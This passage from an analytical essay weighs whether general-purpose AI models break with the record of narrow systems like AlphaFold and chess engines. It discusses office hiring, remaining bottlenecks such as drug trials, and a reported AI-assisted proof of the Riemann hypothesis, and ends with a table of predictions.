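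The timing makes it doubtful that AI explains most of the fall. In October 2025, two and a half years after the decline began, the best agent could match a professional on only one freelance project in 40. AI could still have reduced hiring earlier by making existing staff more productive, or because employers expected it to improve. Overhiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates could also explain the fall. The comparison with a pre-pandemic trend also assumes that the trend would have continued.

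Comparing occupations would give better evidence. If AI is the cause, the shortfall should be largest in the occupations whose work models do best, and it should have grown since late 2025, when models' scores on freelance projects began to rise quickly. A general slowdown in office work would not produce that pattern.

### Which limits are weaker

The biggest change is that one system can do a larger share of a project. Unlike AlphaFold, a general-purpose model can try to read the literature, plan the experiment and write the paper, so it may be able to help with whichever step becomes a bottleneck.

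Choosing questions and checking answers also depend less on people than they used to. TasteVal is evidence about part of choosing questions, and Lean has automated the checking of formal proofs. Models can sometimes check ordinary writing too. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

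Understanding proofs is a new bottleneck. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Mathematicians know the theorem is true, but they can't easily use the proof's main ideas elsewhere until someone extracts them. Models may be able to help with that extraction as well.

Cost is likely to matter less over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if models gained no new abilities. Chess engines also became cheaper to run and moved from special hardware to phones, but they still only play chess.

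Other limits remain much as they were. Drug trials still take years, and regulators must review the results. AI can reduce these delays but not remove them, since better-designed trials might need fewer patients and better drug candidates might be less likely to fail. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, which suggests that people will keep doing most laboratory work that isn't already automated.

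Customers also have to explain what they want and check what they get. Margondai and colleagues point out that claims about AI doing professional tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply usually leave out this work. Making a system more general also doesn't create room for improvement in tasks that have little of it, such as checkers.

Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks still requiring people could become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. Whether this leads to automation depends on the task, because money can pay for more training on office work but can't make a patient's disease progress faster.

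### Degree or kind

General-purpose models differ in kind from the narrow systems if they can do something those systems couldn't do at all, and in degree if they have more of something those systems already had. Which of these is true depends on the ability in question.

Breadth looks like a matter of degree. AlphaZero's algorithm learned three games, Gato learned 604 tasks with one set of weights, and current models handle far more. The unevenness of their abilities also fits a difference of degree. Their ability to write new tools and help design better AI is a difference in kind, because Deep Blue and AlphaFold lacked it entirely. But a difference in kind need not have large effects at once. Programmable computers differed in kind from desk calculators, yet productivity growth took about 50 years to pick up strongly.

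People also disagree about how much the Riemann proof reveals. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams considers this possible but suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

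Yudkowsky's inference resembles Hofstadter's, that only a machine with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Hofstadter was wrong because a special-purpose machine did it. That objection doesn't apply directly to Yudkowsky's inference, since Claude can also write software and do freelance projects. But a weaker version applies, because mathematics, like chess, has exact rules and automatic checking, and Claude had an expert guiding it. The proof is strong evidence about what a general-purpose model can do under those conditions, but weaker evidence about what it can do in medicine or management.

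The two views make different predictions.

| Question | If the models continue the narrow record | If they break with it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on tasks that a computer can't check? | Progress stays far behind mathematics and programming | Models soon catch up, without special training for each task |
| What happens when one step holds up a project? | People do it until someone trains a system for it | The same model takes it over |
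| What happens to the pace of AI research? | It rises as some steps get cheaper, then levels off | It keeps rising as each model helps to build the next |
| What happens to office work? | Tasks change within jobs, and hiring recovers if other causes pass | Hiring falls further in many occupations as models improve |

On the first question, the Remote Labor Index favours a break with the narrow record, unless developers have trained heavily on similar projects. The erratic chess ratings favour continuity, because they suggest that a model can improve greatly in one area while staying the same or getting worse in another. A fairer test would compare several generations of models on a kind of work that no developer had prepared for.

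TasteVal is relevant to the third question, but its trend covers less than a year, and early growth looks the same whether or not it later levels off.
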